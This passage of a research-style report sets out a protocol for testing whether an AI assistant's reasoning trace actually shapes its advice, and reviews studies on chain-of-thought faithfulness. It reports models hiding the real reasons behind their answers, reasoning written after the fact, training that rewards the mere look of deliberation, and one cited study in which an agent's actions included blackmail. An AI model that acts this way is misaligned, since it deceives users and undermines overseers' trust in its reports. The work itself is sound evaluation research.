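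With these numbers, removing the deliberation hardly changes the advice, but altering it changes the advice a great deal. Without a trace, the assistant still has the nurse's message, which gives the savings as eight months, and it makes much the same mix of recommendations. When the trace gives eighteen months instead, the assistant follows the trace. The assistant can therefore follow a deliberation it doesn't need, so an auditor who ran only the savings edit would overestimate how much the deliberation normally contributes.

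The deliberation can influence individual replies even when the overall mix of advice doesn't change. In the unedited runs, the assistant writes a new deliberation each time. Those that dwell on the mother's care might nearly always end in "decline", and the rest in "trial" or "accept". The deliberation would then determine which advice this nurse received, even though the assistant would give the three answers in the same proportions without it. To test for this, the auditor can take one finished deliberation, remove its verdict, and sample 100 replies from it. If the replies still split about 60, 10 and 30, and other deliberations give the same split, the deliberation doesn't determine the advice in single runs either.

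## How would each test be run on an advice question?

To test the nurse's advice, an auditor needs the assistant's raw deliberation, a way to restart the assistant from an edited version of it, and a prediction for each edit. Researchers have already used some steps of the proposed protocol on other tasks, and several others seem to be new.

### Preparing the deliberations

The auditor has the assistant answer the nurse's message 20 times and keeps all 20 deliberations, whatever they recommend. In each one, she marks the considerations (savings, the mother's care, the friendship, autonomy), the sentences that weigh them, and the verdict lines. She then removes every verdict line, including any in the middle of the deliberation.

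*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, offers a precedent for the marking. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering one point that good reasoning should include or avoid. A second expert reviewed every list. When two experts independently checked whether models' responses met the criteria, they mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.75). People can therefore mark deliberation fairly consistently even when the question has no correct answer.

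For each of the 20 deliberations, the auditor samples 20 replies under each condition, which gives 400 replies per condition. A judge who doesn't know the condition codes each reply as trial, accept, decline or no clear recommendation. Replies from the same deliberation will resemble one another, so they provide less information than 400 independent replies would. The auditor should therefore compare replies under the edited and unedited conditions for each deliberation, then check whether the change is consistent across all 20 deliberations.

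Each edit needs two kinds of run. In a fixed-text run, the auditor keeps the rest of the deliberation unchanged and has the assistant reply immediately after it, as in Garcia's *The Last Word Often Wins*. In a continued run, the auditor discards everything after the edit and lets the assistant finish deliberating, as Lanham and colleagues did. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, also uses continued runs, after replacing one step with a thought that contradicts it. If the advice changes in the fixed-text run but not in the continued run, the assistant probably corrected or outweighed the edit when it could continue deliberating.

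The nurse's question is also more useful if the assistant's advice already varies before any edit, because an edit can then shift it in either direction. Hao and colleagues chose requests for which one item appeared in more than 99% of unedited lists. This made the item's disappearance easy to spot, but it left almost no room for an edit to make the item more common.

### Cutting after each consideration

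Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning trace after every sentence and asked for the "single, most likely answer". Neither choice suits advice. A cut after "Then there is her mother" stops the assistant before it has weighed anything, and asking for a single answer keeps it from giving conditional advice.

The auditor should cut the deliberation at each point where the assistant has finished weighing a consideration. If it covers savings, the mother's care, the friendship and autonomy in that order, there are five versions to test, from an empty deliberation to the full one. For each version, she ends the deliberation there and lets the assistant write its usual full reply. Forcing an answer from a shortened deliberation is an established method, but cutting by consideration is a proposal.

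The order of the paragraphs can spoil this comparison. If the advice changes after the paragraph on the mother's care, that paragraph may be important, or the assistant may give extra weight to whatever it read last. Shuffling the paragraphs by hand would break links such as "given how thin her savings are", so it would be better to collect more deliberations until the assistant has put each consideration first in some and last in others. If it always starts with the savings, the auditor will have to shuffle by hand and treat the result with more caution.

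### Four edits in place of a mistake

Advice rarely contains a plain mistake to plant, so the auditor uses four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Original text | Edited text | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstated fact | "Her savings would last eight months." | "Her savings would last eighteen months." | More replies recommend accepting |
| Reversed weighing | "That is a thin cushion, which counts against leaving." | "That is a comfortable cushion, which counts in favour of leaving." | More replies recommend accepting |
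| Swapped value | "What matters most is her independence." | "What matters most is a steady income." | More replies recommend declining |
| Irrelevant consideration | No such sentence | "The clinic is in a former bakery." | No change |

The reversed weighing changes which option a consideration supports, while the swapped value changes what the decision is meant to achieve. The nurse's message should also mention the former bakery in every condition. Otherwise the added sentence would be made up as well as irrelevant, and the assistant might react to the fabrication.

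The auditor writes down her predictions before she sees any replies, and they have to account for how often unedited replies give each recommendation. If only 10% of unedited replies recommend accepting, an edit that favours caution can lower that share by at most 10 points, so she should predict a rise in the share that recommend declining.

Each of the first three edits also needs an opposite. For the savings, one version changes eight months to eighteen and another changes it to two. Both contradict the nurse's message and may disturb the assistant, but if it uses the content, they should move the advice in opposite directions:

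directional effect = share accepting with eighteen months − share accepting with two months

In an invented example, 10% of unedited replies recommend accepting. If 45% do so with the eighteen-month edit and 4% with the two-month edit, the directional effect is 41 percentage points. If 25% do so with either edit, the effect is zero, and the rise from 10% probably comes from the disturbance of editing. Subtracting one share from the other removes only the disturbance that both edits cause equally. Pairing the edits is a proposal, but predicting a direction has precedent, since every reason that Hao and colleagues inserted favoured leaving out a particular item.

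Their results also show why an edit shouldn't contain a recommendation. DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 44% of lists after a sensible reason for leaving it out, but in only 26% after an absurd one, that the model hates humans. Two Qwen models included it at about the same rate after either kind of reason, in 7 to 14% of lists. The models were apparently following the instruction to avoid the item, regardless of the reason. So none of the edits to the nurse's deliberation contains a recommendation.

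### Why the assistant can correct a fact but not a weighing

The assistant can use the nurse's message to correct a misstated fact, but it has no text from which to copy an original judgement. It may still resist a reversed weighing if it consistently leans one way on its own.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of evidence affects how often a model recovers from an error. They planted three kinds of wrong number in GPT-4's reasoning about math word problems: a number miscopied from earlier text, a wrong result of a calculation, and a wrong result that the reasoning then repeated. GPT-4 recovered the right answer most often from miscopied numbers and least often from repeated wrong results. The misstated savings are like a miscopied number, while a reversed weighing is closer to a wrong result, because the weighing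 first appears in the reasoning itself.

They also found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. An edit to eighty months of savings would therefore be a poor choice, while an edit to nine months would hardly change the case for leaving. The models also recovered more often when the preceding text contained ten random wrong characters, so a typing error in an edit could prompt a correction. In a fixed-text run, the auditor should change every mention of the savings, or the deliberation will contradict itself.

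Models sometimes recovered without pointing out the error. To distinguish a silent recovery from advice that doesn't depend on the savings, the auditor can also change the savings in the nurse's message to eighteen months. If the advice still doesn't change, the assistant isn't responding to the savings. If it changes only when the message and the deliberation both say eighteen months, the assistant was probably relying on the message.

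### Rewording without changing the weight

A reworded deliberation has to keep every consideration and its weight. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, rewording shifted the emphasis. In the original reasoning, being waves is "the only similarity" between light and sound. In the reworded version, both are waves "but they differ in many fundamental ways", and the sentence naming the answer is missing.

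A second reader should therefore rate each consideration in both versions, from −3 (strongly against the partnership) to +3 (strongly for it), without seeing any replies or knowing which version is the original. The auditor discards a paraphrase if any rating changes sign or moves by more than one point between versions. She does this before sampling replies, so she can't select paraphrases that favour a particular result.

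The advice is predicted to stay within the noise floor. The auditor should test two paraphrases of each deliberation. If both move the advice the same way, they may share a change in emphasis that the reader missed. If they move it in different ways, the assistant is probably sensitive to details of wording. The second reader and the double paraphrase are proposals.

### Filler and placebo deliberation

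For the filler test, the auditor replaces the whole deliberation with one of the following and has the assistant reply immediately:

- nothing
- a single ellipsis
- a row of dots as long as the original deliberation
- placebo deliberation of the same length

Zaman and Srivastava used a single ellipsis because they found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. If the dots and the ellipsis lead to different advice, either the extra computation or the strangeness of a long row of dots could be the reason.

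The placebo is modelled on the uninformative thoughts of Yang and colleagues. For the nurse, it might begin: "This is a big decision, and there is a lot to think about. Let me take it slowly." It shouldn't mention any of her circumstances or claim that the thinking is finished. Because this text sounds cautious, the proposal here is to also use an upbeat placebo, such as "What an interesting question! There is plenty to explore here." If the assistant recommends a trial period more often after the cautious version than after the upbeat one, tone alone can change the advice.

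Removing a model's deliberation can lower its accuracy far less than replacing it with a misleading one. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) compared the two on 400 choices between actions in simulated household tasks. A model trained to judge actions got 86.50% right when it reasoned freely, 80.75% when it chose without giving a rationale, and 50.75% when the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale.

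After reading the wrong rationale, the model chose the action that rationale supported in 28.25% of cases. In about a fifth of the responses, it apparently chose neither action. The auditor would code these as "no clear recommendation".

### A deliberation written for someone else

The transplant test gives the nurse a deliberation that the assistant wrote for a person with different savings:

1. The auditor writes a second message, identical to the nurse's except that the savings would last eighteen months.
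2. The assistant writes 20 deliberations for it, and the auditor keeps them all.
3. She removes the verdict lines and places each deliberation under the original message.
4. The assistant replies to the original message.
5. She repeats the procedure in reverse, placing the original deliberations under the eighteen-month message.

The transplanted text is more coherent than a deliberation with one altered number, because the assistant reasoned from eighteen months of savings throughout. It may also have written differently about the friendship, since a failed business might do less damage to someone with more savings.

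The ordinary replies to both messages complete the four combinations of message and deliberation, so the auditor can calculate the direct and indirect effects described earlier.

Yang and colleagues did something similar with mathematics questions. They had another model alter each question slightly so that its answer changed, for example by asking for a polynomial's value at 6 instead of 8. They then inserted reasoning about the altered question under the original question. The fixed trace that Lin and colleagues gave their driving model also came from that model's own outputs.

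Keeping all 20 deliberations avoids the selection that made the transplants by Macar and colleagues harder to interpret.

The transplanted deliberation still contradicts the nurse's message wherever it mentions eighteen months, so the auditor should also run a version that leaves out the number but keeps the conclusions drawn from it, such as "she could get through a slow first year".

### Controls for every test

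The same controls apply throughout:

- Question only. Where Garcia compares accuracy with and without a trace, the auditor checks whether the two mixes of recommendations differ by more than the noise floor. If they don't, resistance to an edit tells her little, although a change in the advice still shows that the assistant can follow the text.
- No verdict lines. The auditor can put them back in one extra condition to see how much the assistant copies.
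- Edits at every position. Garcia also wrote problems whose early steps set out the quantities and whose last steps didn't restate the answer. Corrupting the first third lowered accuracy by 77 points. In a deliberation without a verdict, the early text may likewise matter most.
- Resampled replacements. At the point of each reversed weighing, the auditor has the assistant write the next sentence 100 times and looks for one that makes the opposite judgement. If she finds one, she tests it alongside the hand-written edit.
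- Repeated baselines. She runs the unedited condition at the start and again at the end, in case the developer has updated the model in between.

### How the prompt and the reply can spoil a comparison

A small change to the prompt can alter the result of a corruption test. When Yee and colleagues added a request to notice and fix mistakes, recoveries became slightly more common in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus but did not detectably increase in Llama 3. The auditor should use the same prompt in every condition, then repeat the main comparisons with a second wording.

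A more serious problem is that an assistant that doesn't deliberate before its reply may deliberate in the reply itself. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the reasoning mode in five models and set a sixth model's reasoning to its minimum. Using a language model to check for explicit reasoning before each final answer, they found it in about 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions, and nearly all responses to open-ended questions.

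When the researchers also told the models to answer without reasoning, 62% of the open-ended responses still contained some. Accuracy on the open-ended questions fell by about 15 points in the five models with reasoning fully off.

The open-ended questions were mathematical problems, which usually need some working, so the figures may differ for advice. But when the same exam questions were asked in two forms, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 37% of responses to the yes-or-no version and 90% of responses to the open-ended version. Asking for full advice is therefore likely to bring the deliberation back.

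In the nurse's case, the auditor might think she was comparing advice with and without deliberation when the assistant had only moved the deliberation into its reply. The same could happen if she cut the deliberation short or replaced it with a row of dots. The advice would then seem to depend on deliberation less than it does.

One remedy is to make the reply begin with the recommendation. Lei and colleagues tried this by starting the models' responses with "The answer is". In four models, average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%, partly because the researchers scored the first answer and ignored later corrections. Accuracy also fell by nine points on yes-or-no questions, where the models had rarely reasoned visibly, so the forced opening itself seems to impair the models' answers.

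The auditor could instead run each condition twice, once with the assistant replying normally and once with it told to begin with its recommendation. Both formats should include the full deliberation as a condition, so that she can measure the effect of the format separately. The judge should note which replies give reasons before the recommendation, and the auditor should report those replies separately.

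### What different results would support

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The advice is the same without the deliberation, and edits don't change it | The advice doesn't depend on the written deliberation | The assistant may have deliberated again in its reply or corrected the edits |
| The advice is the same without the deliberation, but paired edits move it as predicted | The assistant can follow a deliberation that it doesn't need | Whether its own deliberations decide individual replies |
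| Removing the deliberation changes the advice, and a placebo restores it | Tone or style is enough to produce the usual advice | Whether the placebo happens to favour that advice |
| Removing the deliberation changes the advice, and dots restore it | The assistant doesn't need the written content | Whether it used the dots for computation |
| Removing the deliberation changes the advice, dots and placebos don't restore it, and paired edits move it as predicted | The content of the deliberation does causal work | Whether an unmentioned influence also affects the advice |
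| Both edits in a pair move the advice the same way | The edits disturb the assistant | Whether it would respond to a less disruptive edit |
| A reversed weighing changes the advice, but a misstated fact doesn't | The assistant uses the judgement about the savings | Whether it corrected the figure or ignored it |
| Edits matter only when they change a verdict line | The assistant copies the verdict | Whether its reasons produced the original verdict |
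| Resampled edits change the advice, but hand-written ones don't | The hand-written edits were a poor test | Which feature of the resampled text mattered |
| A paraphrase changes the advice as much as a reversed weighing does | The assistant is sensitive to wording, or the paraphrase changed a weight | Whether the reversed weighing worked through its content |

The fifth result comes closest to meeting the conditions for concluding that the deliberation caused the advice. To check for an unmentioned influence as well, the auditor has to change the nurse's message, for example by adding the brother's remark that the idea is mad. The auditor can then see whether the advice changes and whether the new deliberations mention him. She should also repeat the protocol with other people's questions.

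### When the raw deliberation is hidden

Several leading models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, show users only a summary of their reasoning. *MoReBench* scores these summaries as a form of self-report when the raw trace is unavailable, but warns that summaries and raw traces aren't strictly comparable. A summary can't be used for an editing test, because the assistant wrote its advice from the raw trace. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiments because they couldn't access the reasoning.

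An outside auditor can run the full protocol on an open model, but the result may not hold for the assistant that the nurse used. With a closed assistant, the auditor can ask for the deliberation as part of the visible reply, edit it, and send it back with a request for advice. The assistant may still do hidden reasoning before it answers and restore what the auditor removed. Turning off the hidden reasoning would help, but not every developer allows it.

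The assistant may also treat the returned text as the user's opinion, as happened when Hao and colleagues moved their instruction from the trace to the user's message. If editing the visible deliberation changes the advice, the auditor learns that the assistant can follow a deliberation it is given. If the advice stays the same, she learns little about the assistant's hidden deliberation.

She can always change the nurse's message. Doing so shows whether the savings or the brother's remark affects the advice, and whether the summary mentions them, but not whether they affect the advice through the deliberation.

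A developer could run the full protocol on its own assistant and publish the counts for each condition without releasing the raw traces. The auditor would supply the edits and predictions in advance, so the developer couldn't choose them after seeing the results.

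## What has been found on tasks that resemble advice?

A request like the nurse's has no correct answer, involves considerations that favor different choices, and calls for a free-form reply about one person's circumstances. Existing studies use tasks with only some of these features. Those that edit the reasoning trace mostly use tasks with list or multiple-choice answers. The study with the most realistic requests for advice only switches the model's reasoning on and off, which gives less direct evidence of whether the reasoning determines the advice.

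### Lists with no correct answer

Asking for the "greatest" or "most famous" examples of something is like asking for advice in that several answers are defensible. Hao and colleagues used 50 such requests with three open reasoning models and inserted sensible or absurd reasons for leaving out an expected item. Across 45,000 lists, the share that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%.

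The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. They counted a reply as disclosing the inserted reason only if the model restated that reason as its own.

| Model | Disclosed an absurd reason | Disclosed a sensible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Qwen3-235B usually named a sensible reason, although its rate ranged from 16% to 99% across the 50 requests. Some rates may be too low because the researchers appear to have asked the question after every list, including those that still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often had no omission to explain because it had kept the item. Even so, the low rates suggest that the nurse would learn little by asking the assistant why it recommended a trial period.

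The lists also differ greatly from advice in that they don't involve anyone's personal circumstances, and the inserted text nearly dictated the answer. The effect also varied by request. DeepSeek-R1's inclusion rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the 50 requests, even though all followed the same template. An auditor who tests a single career question could therefore get a result that doesn't hold for another.

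### Multiple-choice questions that call for judgement

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, but mostly of kinds where writing a trace does little to improve accuracy, such as common-sense questions and the analytical problems in law school admission tests. For each question, they compared the option a model favoured before writing a trace with the one it chose afterwards.

The results depended on the model's training. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model, changed their answers in 65% of cases. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning changed theirs in 24%, and ordinary instruction-tuned models in 25%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on the trace for these questions, while the other two kinds often write it after their answer is already settled.

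The distilled models started out much less certain than the others, so their first answers may have been little better than guesses. A random guess among four options would differ from the final answer 75% of the time, so the 65% may mean that these models had no settled answer before the trace, in which case the trace could have produced one.

The models' confidence in the final answer often rose sharply near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the whole trace. But the last step may have stated a verdict that the model then copied into its answer, as in Garcia's experiments.

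For reasoning models, the trace may also have had an effect in the 76% of cases outside the 24%. In QwQ-32B, one of these models, the probability of the final answer shifted during the trace even when the answer stayed the same. The reasoning models also corrected a wrong first answer more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

The gap between types of model matters when choosing which to test. Much of the resampling work by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues used a distilled model. The assistants most people ask for advice are probably closer to the reasoning models. If so, their deliberation may influence their answers less than experiments on distilled models suggest.

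### Considerations that conflict

The nurse's savings and her mother's care count against the partnership, and the autonomy she would gain counts for it. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether this kind of conflict makes a model rely more on its reasoning. They wrote four artificial tasks with 100 examples each and measured step necessity on each. In the task with conflicting evidence, a film review might include the phrase "terrible acting but beautiful story", and the model had to call the review positive or negative.

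| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Several features to combine | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Arithmetic in sequence | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

In the first three models, necessity was much higher with conflicting cues than with a single cue. The paper also says that conflict consistently produced the highest necessity in these models, but GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on two other tasks. MiniMax-M2.5's figures are hard to interpret. Its 100% would mean that deleting any sentence reversed its verdict on a review with one obvious cue, which seems unlikely. Software that failed to parse its replies could explain the figure.

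Basu and Chakraborty attribute the changed answers to the model having to weigh competing signals, so that removing one changes the result. That is plausible, but a review with one good point and one bad point is also nearly balanced, so some of the answers may have changed between unedited runs too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to measure how often answers change without any edits and record the direction of each change. If the model relies on its steps, deleting the sentence about the beautiful story should make the verdict more negative.

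There is some reason to expect the same effect in real dilemmas, because no single fact about the nurse settles her question, so the assistant can't get the answer from one cue. But the film reviews allowed only two verdicts, while advice usually allows a compromise. An assistant could recommend a trial period whenever it detects a conflict, without working out which side is stronger. Conflict would then make a stock answer more likely and the deliberation less important.

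Edits will probably change advice more often in close cases than in clear ones, but Basu and Chakraborty's experiment doesn't show that deliberation usually decides the close cases. Even in their conflicting task, at least 65% of deletions left the answer unchanged in the first three models. The résumé study by Macar and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because single remarks mostly had small effects even though the decisions were close.

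### Medical exam questions

People often ask assistants for medical advice. The experiments on medical reasoning use exam questions with one correct option, although a doctor choosing a treatment may have several defensible options.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the reasoning traces of 14 models on four sets of such questions. They cut a trace in half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, inserted a neutral sentence or swapped neighbouring steps, then let the model continue. In 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy after these edits was within 1.6 percentage points of the original. Seven models became slightly more accurate, though most of these gains could have been due to chance.

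Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar answers, but the paper also reports how often the answers changed for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. They changed at most 1% of the time for four of the seven kinds of edit, including replacing a decisive word. This is fairly strong evidence that these four kinds of edit didn't affect this model's final answers.

But the edits left the question intact, so a model could solve it again as it continued. Most of the models also did well without a trace, and among nine open models, the median accuracy was 0.4 points higher without one. In this respect, the exam questions resemble the knowledge questions on which Lanham and colleagues found that models relied little on the trace. A patient's question about whether to have an operation might be different, because the answer would depend on what the patient cares about as well as medical facts.

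The paper's headline result comes from editing the question rather than the trace. The researchers changed a patient's age, negated a symptom or reversed the severity of a condition, then checked whether 11 open models mentioned the change in their new traces and whether their answers changed. In 72.9% of cases, the trace didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, when the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug.

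Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. The traces are more worrying, because the new detail appeared in only about 10% of cases. The combined figure was almost the same, at 74.3%, when a second language model judged the traces by meaning instead of by matching words, which can miss a fact that was taken into account but not repeated.

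An auditor could check for the same problem in the nurse's case without editing any traces. She could change the savings in the message from eight months to two and see whether the deliberation still describes eight months of savings. If it does, the assistant is not reasoning about the situation in the message. The 11 open models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger assistants may do this less often.

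Deleting single steps from finished explanations gives less consistent results. On 486 medical questions, Basu and Chakraborty found that a deletion changed Claude Opus's answer less than 2% of the time. Two models that reason before replying changed their answers more often, o4-mini 24% of the time and Grok-4's reasoning mode 48%. Replies that the software couldn't read may have inflated these two figures, as on the film reviews.

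### A redaction test that edits the question

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the phrase in the question that each step relied on. The paper's sample prompts show that the researchers then blanked out the quoted phrase in the question and asked the model to start again, although the paper describes this as removing one reasoning step at a time. The experiment therefore tests whether the answer depends on the facts the model cites, not on the text of its reasoning steps.

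On average, 10 to 12% of these redactions changed the answer. The figure is probably low partly because some of the redacted information also appeared elsewhere in the text. In the paper's example, the researchers blanked out a baby's "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that the redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them, and treat this as likely evidence that the reasoning was post hoc. They compare two rates. The damage rate is the share of redactions that spoil an answer that was right to begin with, and the rescue rate is the share that fix one that was wrong. But the models got most questions right, so the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes:

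change in accuracy = rescue rate × share wrong − damage rate × share right

For ChatGPT-5, which answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, this gives:

0.31 × 0.08 − 0.05 × 0.92 ≈ −0.02

The redactions therefore did more harm than good overall, even though the rescue rate was six times the damage rate. The rescue rate is based on only eight questions. The same calculation for Claude gives a fall of about 8 points, which matches the paper's table but not its text, which gives 1 point.

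The study also included real requests for advice. The researchers had each model write a short reply to each of 30 posts from a medical forum, then asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the replies. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5's accuracy at 4.0 out of 5, Claude's at 3.7 and Gemini's at 3.5. The laypeople rated all three about equally on how trustworthy, clear and useful they were. People in the nurse's position may therefore have trouble telling better advice from worse by reading it. But the researchers didn't change anything in these conversations, so the ratings don't show whether any reasoning shaped the advice.

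Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for ways to score medical reasoning, including whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. They found only one clinical study that tested this by intervention, by Afolabi and colleagues, and it used only multiple-choice questions. They say the field still lacks a version of this test that works on free text, covers a patient's records over time, and forms part of a scoring rubric.

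The review isn't exhaustive. A single reviewer screened the sources, and the review doesn't mention the audit by Xu and colleagues, which appeared in August 2026. It also describes the redactions as edits to the reasoning steps, but they were edits to the question. Apart from that audit, then, there is even less evidence from trace edits in medicine than the review suggests.

### Personal counsel with thinking on and off

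*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests whether assistants give good counsel to Muslims, and its requests are the closest to the nurse's. Most of its 140 scenarios are dilemmas that anyone might face. In one, a colleague takes credit for the user's work, and the user wants to tell the team what the colleague is really like. In another, a user wants to cut off a mother who constantly criticises. After the assistant replies, the user pushes back in one of six ways, such as by insisting or flattering it, which makes 840 conversations per model. Two language models then score the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (excellent) in steps of 0.5, using Islamic texts as the standard.

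Kadous and Olsen ran three of the models again with their thinking mode switched on:

| Model | Average score, thinking off | Average score, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.34 | −0.30 |
| GLM-5.1 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.20 |

None of the changes is larger than 0.05, and all are within the margin of error. By this standard, thinking first didn't make the advice noticeably better or worse on average.

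It could still have changed a lot of the advice. Gemma's rise of 0.04 could mean that 68 of the 840 replies improved by one step and the rest kept the same score:

68 × 0.5 / 840 ≈ 0.04

But it could also mean that 318 replies improved by one step and 250 got worse by one step, which is also a net gain of 68 steps. Thinking would then have changed the score of two in three replies while leaving the average the same.

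Another comparison in the paper shows that this can happen to some extent. With a one-page guide to good counsel, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged +0.70 and Ansari, an Islamic assistant built on it, averaged +0.66. Their scores still differed in 246 of the 840 conversations, with Gemini doing better in 144 and Ansari in 102. Some of these differences must be noise, because each system replied only once per conversation and the two judges gave exactly the same score only 66% of the time. Kadous and Olsen report only the averages for thinking on and off.

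Even the individual scores could fail to show a change in the advice, because they measure its quality and not what it recommends. If the assistant told one user to confront the colleague in private and another to speak to a manager, both replies might score +0.5.

Kadous and Olsen conclude that the models' main problem is failing to recognise whom they are advising, rather than a lack of reasoning. Telling these three models that the user was a practising Muslim raised their scores by 0.43 to 0.60, more than ten times the effect of thinking. But the researchers tested thinking only with prompts that didn't mention the user's faith, which gave the models little reason to consider religion in their deliberation. Thinking might have helped more if the models had been told the user's faith and needed to apply it to the dilemma.

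Switching thinking off may not remove the deliberation, since Lei and colleagues found that models often reason in the reply instead. And if thinking did change the advice, comparing advice given with and without it couldn't show whether the change came from the reasons in the trace or just from the extra computation.

### Free-form advice with an edited trace

None of these studies edits the trace behind free-form advice on a moral dilemma, money, a career or a relationship. Bakshi and colleagues studied financial advice but changed the client's profile in the prompt. *MoReBench* scores deliberation about moral dilemmas without editing it. Macar and colleagues edited or resampled traces that led to consequential decisions, but the outputs were an AI agent's own actions, such as blackmail, and yes-or-no verdicts on job candidates. Any estimate of how much an assistant's deliberation contributes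 to advice like the nurse's is therefore a guess based on other tasks.

*JaleesBench* would be a practical place to start measuring whether deliberation determines advice. Its scenarios and code are public, and two of the three models that Kadous and Olsen ran with thinking on, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.1, have open weights, so a researcher could restart them from an edited reasoning trace. For example, in the scenario where a user wants to cut off her mother, the researcher could reverse the assistant's judgement of how much harm the contact does, then count how often the assistant still agrees to write the message.

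## Do the tests still work when visible deliberation is rewarded?

Even if reversing a judgement in the deliberation changes the assistant's advice today, it may not after the next round of training. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which makes responses that receive a high score, or reward, more likely. For advice, the reward can come from human raters or from a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer.

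If the raters see the deliberation, they can tell whether it mentions the nurse's mother, considers both sides and hesitates in sensible places, but not whether any of this affected the advice. The same text earns the same reward whether or not the advice depended on it, so training can increase visible deliberation without making the advice depend on it more.

Reward models may be especially prone to rewarding the appearance of deliberation. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait, let me think" significantly influenced models judging answers. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that judges treat a bare "let me think" as real reasoning.

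*TRACE* (2026) rewarded a model for the form of its reasoning. It scored traces partly on whether they contained the components of a well-built argument, and added a bonus that encouraged more than 30 sentences. Accuracy rose more than it did with rewards for correctness and length alone, which the paper takes as a sign of sounder reasoning. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the model used the argument it wrote, and advice can't be checked for accuracy.

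An auditor can test the assistant before and after training that rewards visible deliberation, to see whether the added deliberation affects the advice. Suppose the average deliberation grows from four considerations to nine, but changing the savings to eighteen months or to two still moves the advice by the same 41 points. The training has then added considerations without making the advice any more responsive to the savings. She should compare the size of such effects rather than the share of sentences that affect the advice. If the advice depends on three sentences out of ten, and training adds ten sentences of padding, the share falls from 30% to 15% although the advice still depends on the same three sentences.

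### Asking a model to justify each step

A prompt can also increase visible deliberation. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step in its reasoning about a film review was necessary and what would change without it. Compared with the standard prompt, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but step necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

They conclude that prompting can't create faithfulness, but an experiment with one model and 100 reviews is too small to show that. Because the responses were longer, the average number of steps whose removal changed the answer also rose, from roughly 1.7 to 2.7. But the difference in necessity is too small to mean much, since apparently the same standard prompt gave 11.9% in another comparison. In that comparison, a prompt to go through the key signs of sentiment one by one raised necessity to 20.6%, while accuracy fell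 from 95% to 76%. So a prompt may be able to make answers depend more on the steps without making the answers better.

### Behaviours that look like careful thought

Training for reasoning makes traces look more deliberative. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared thinking models with ordinary ones across 15 small open models, some of which also read images. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in 15,282 traces. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated its lift:

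lift = share correct when the behaviour is present − share correct when it is absent

Hard questions may cause both hesitation and wrong answers, so they also had Qwen3-4B answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each and compared traces for the same problem.

| Behaviour | Share of traces, thinking models | Share of traces, ordinary models | Lift in text-only models, points | Lift on the same problem, thinking Qwen3-4B, points |
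| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |

Expressions of doubt became much more common but did not predict success. Self-correction did predict success, especially in the same-problem comparison, so the three behaviours should not all be dismissed as show. Confidence that matched the quality of the reasoning was one of the strongest predictors, with a lift of 80 points in the text-only models, but thinking models showed it no more often than ordinary ones. The 80-point lift is probably inflated, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it judged whether the confidence was appropriate.

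These are correlations with accuracy, not tests of causal influence. Doubt may also be more useful in advice, where the nurse benefits from hearing that the options are closely matched. But an auditor can't treat the number of times the assistant writes "on the other hand" as evidence that it weighed anything.

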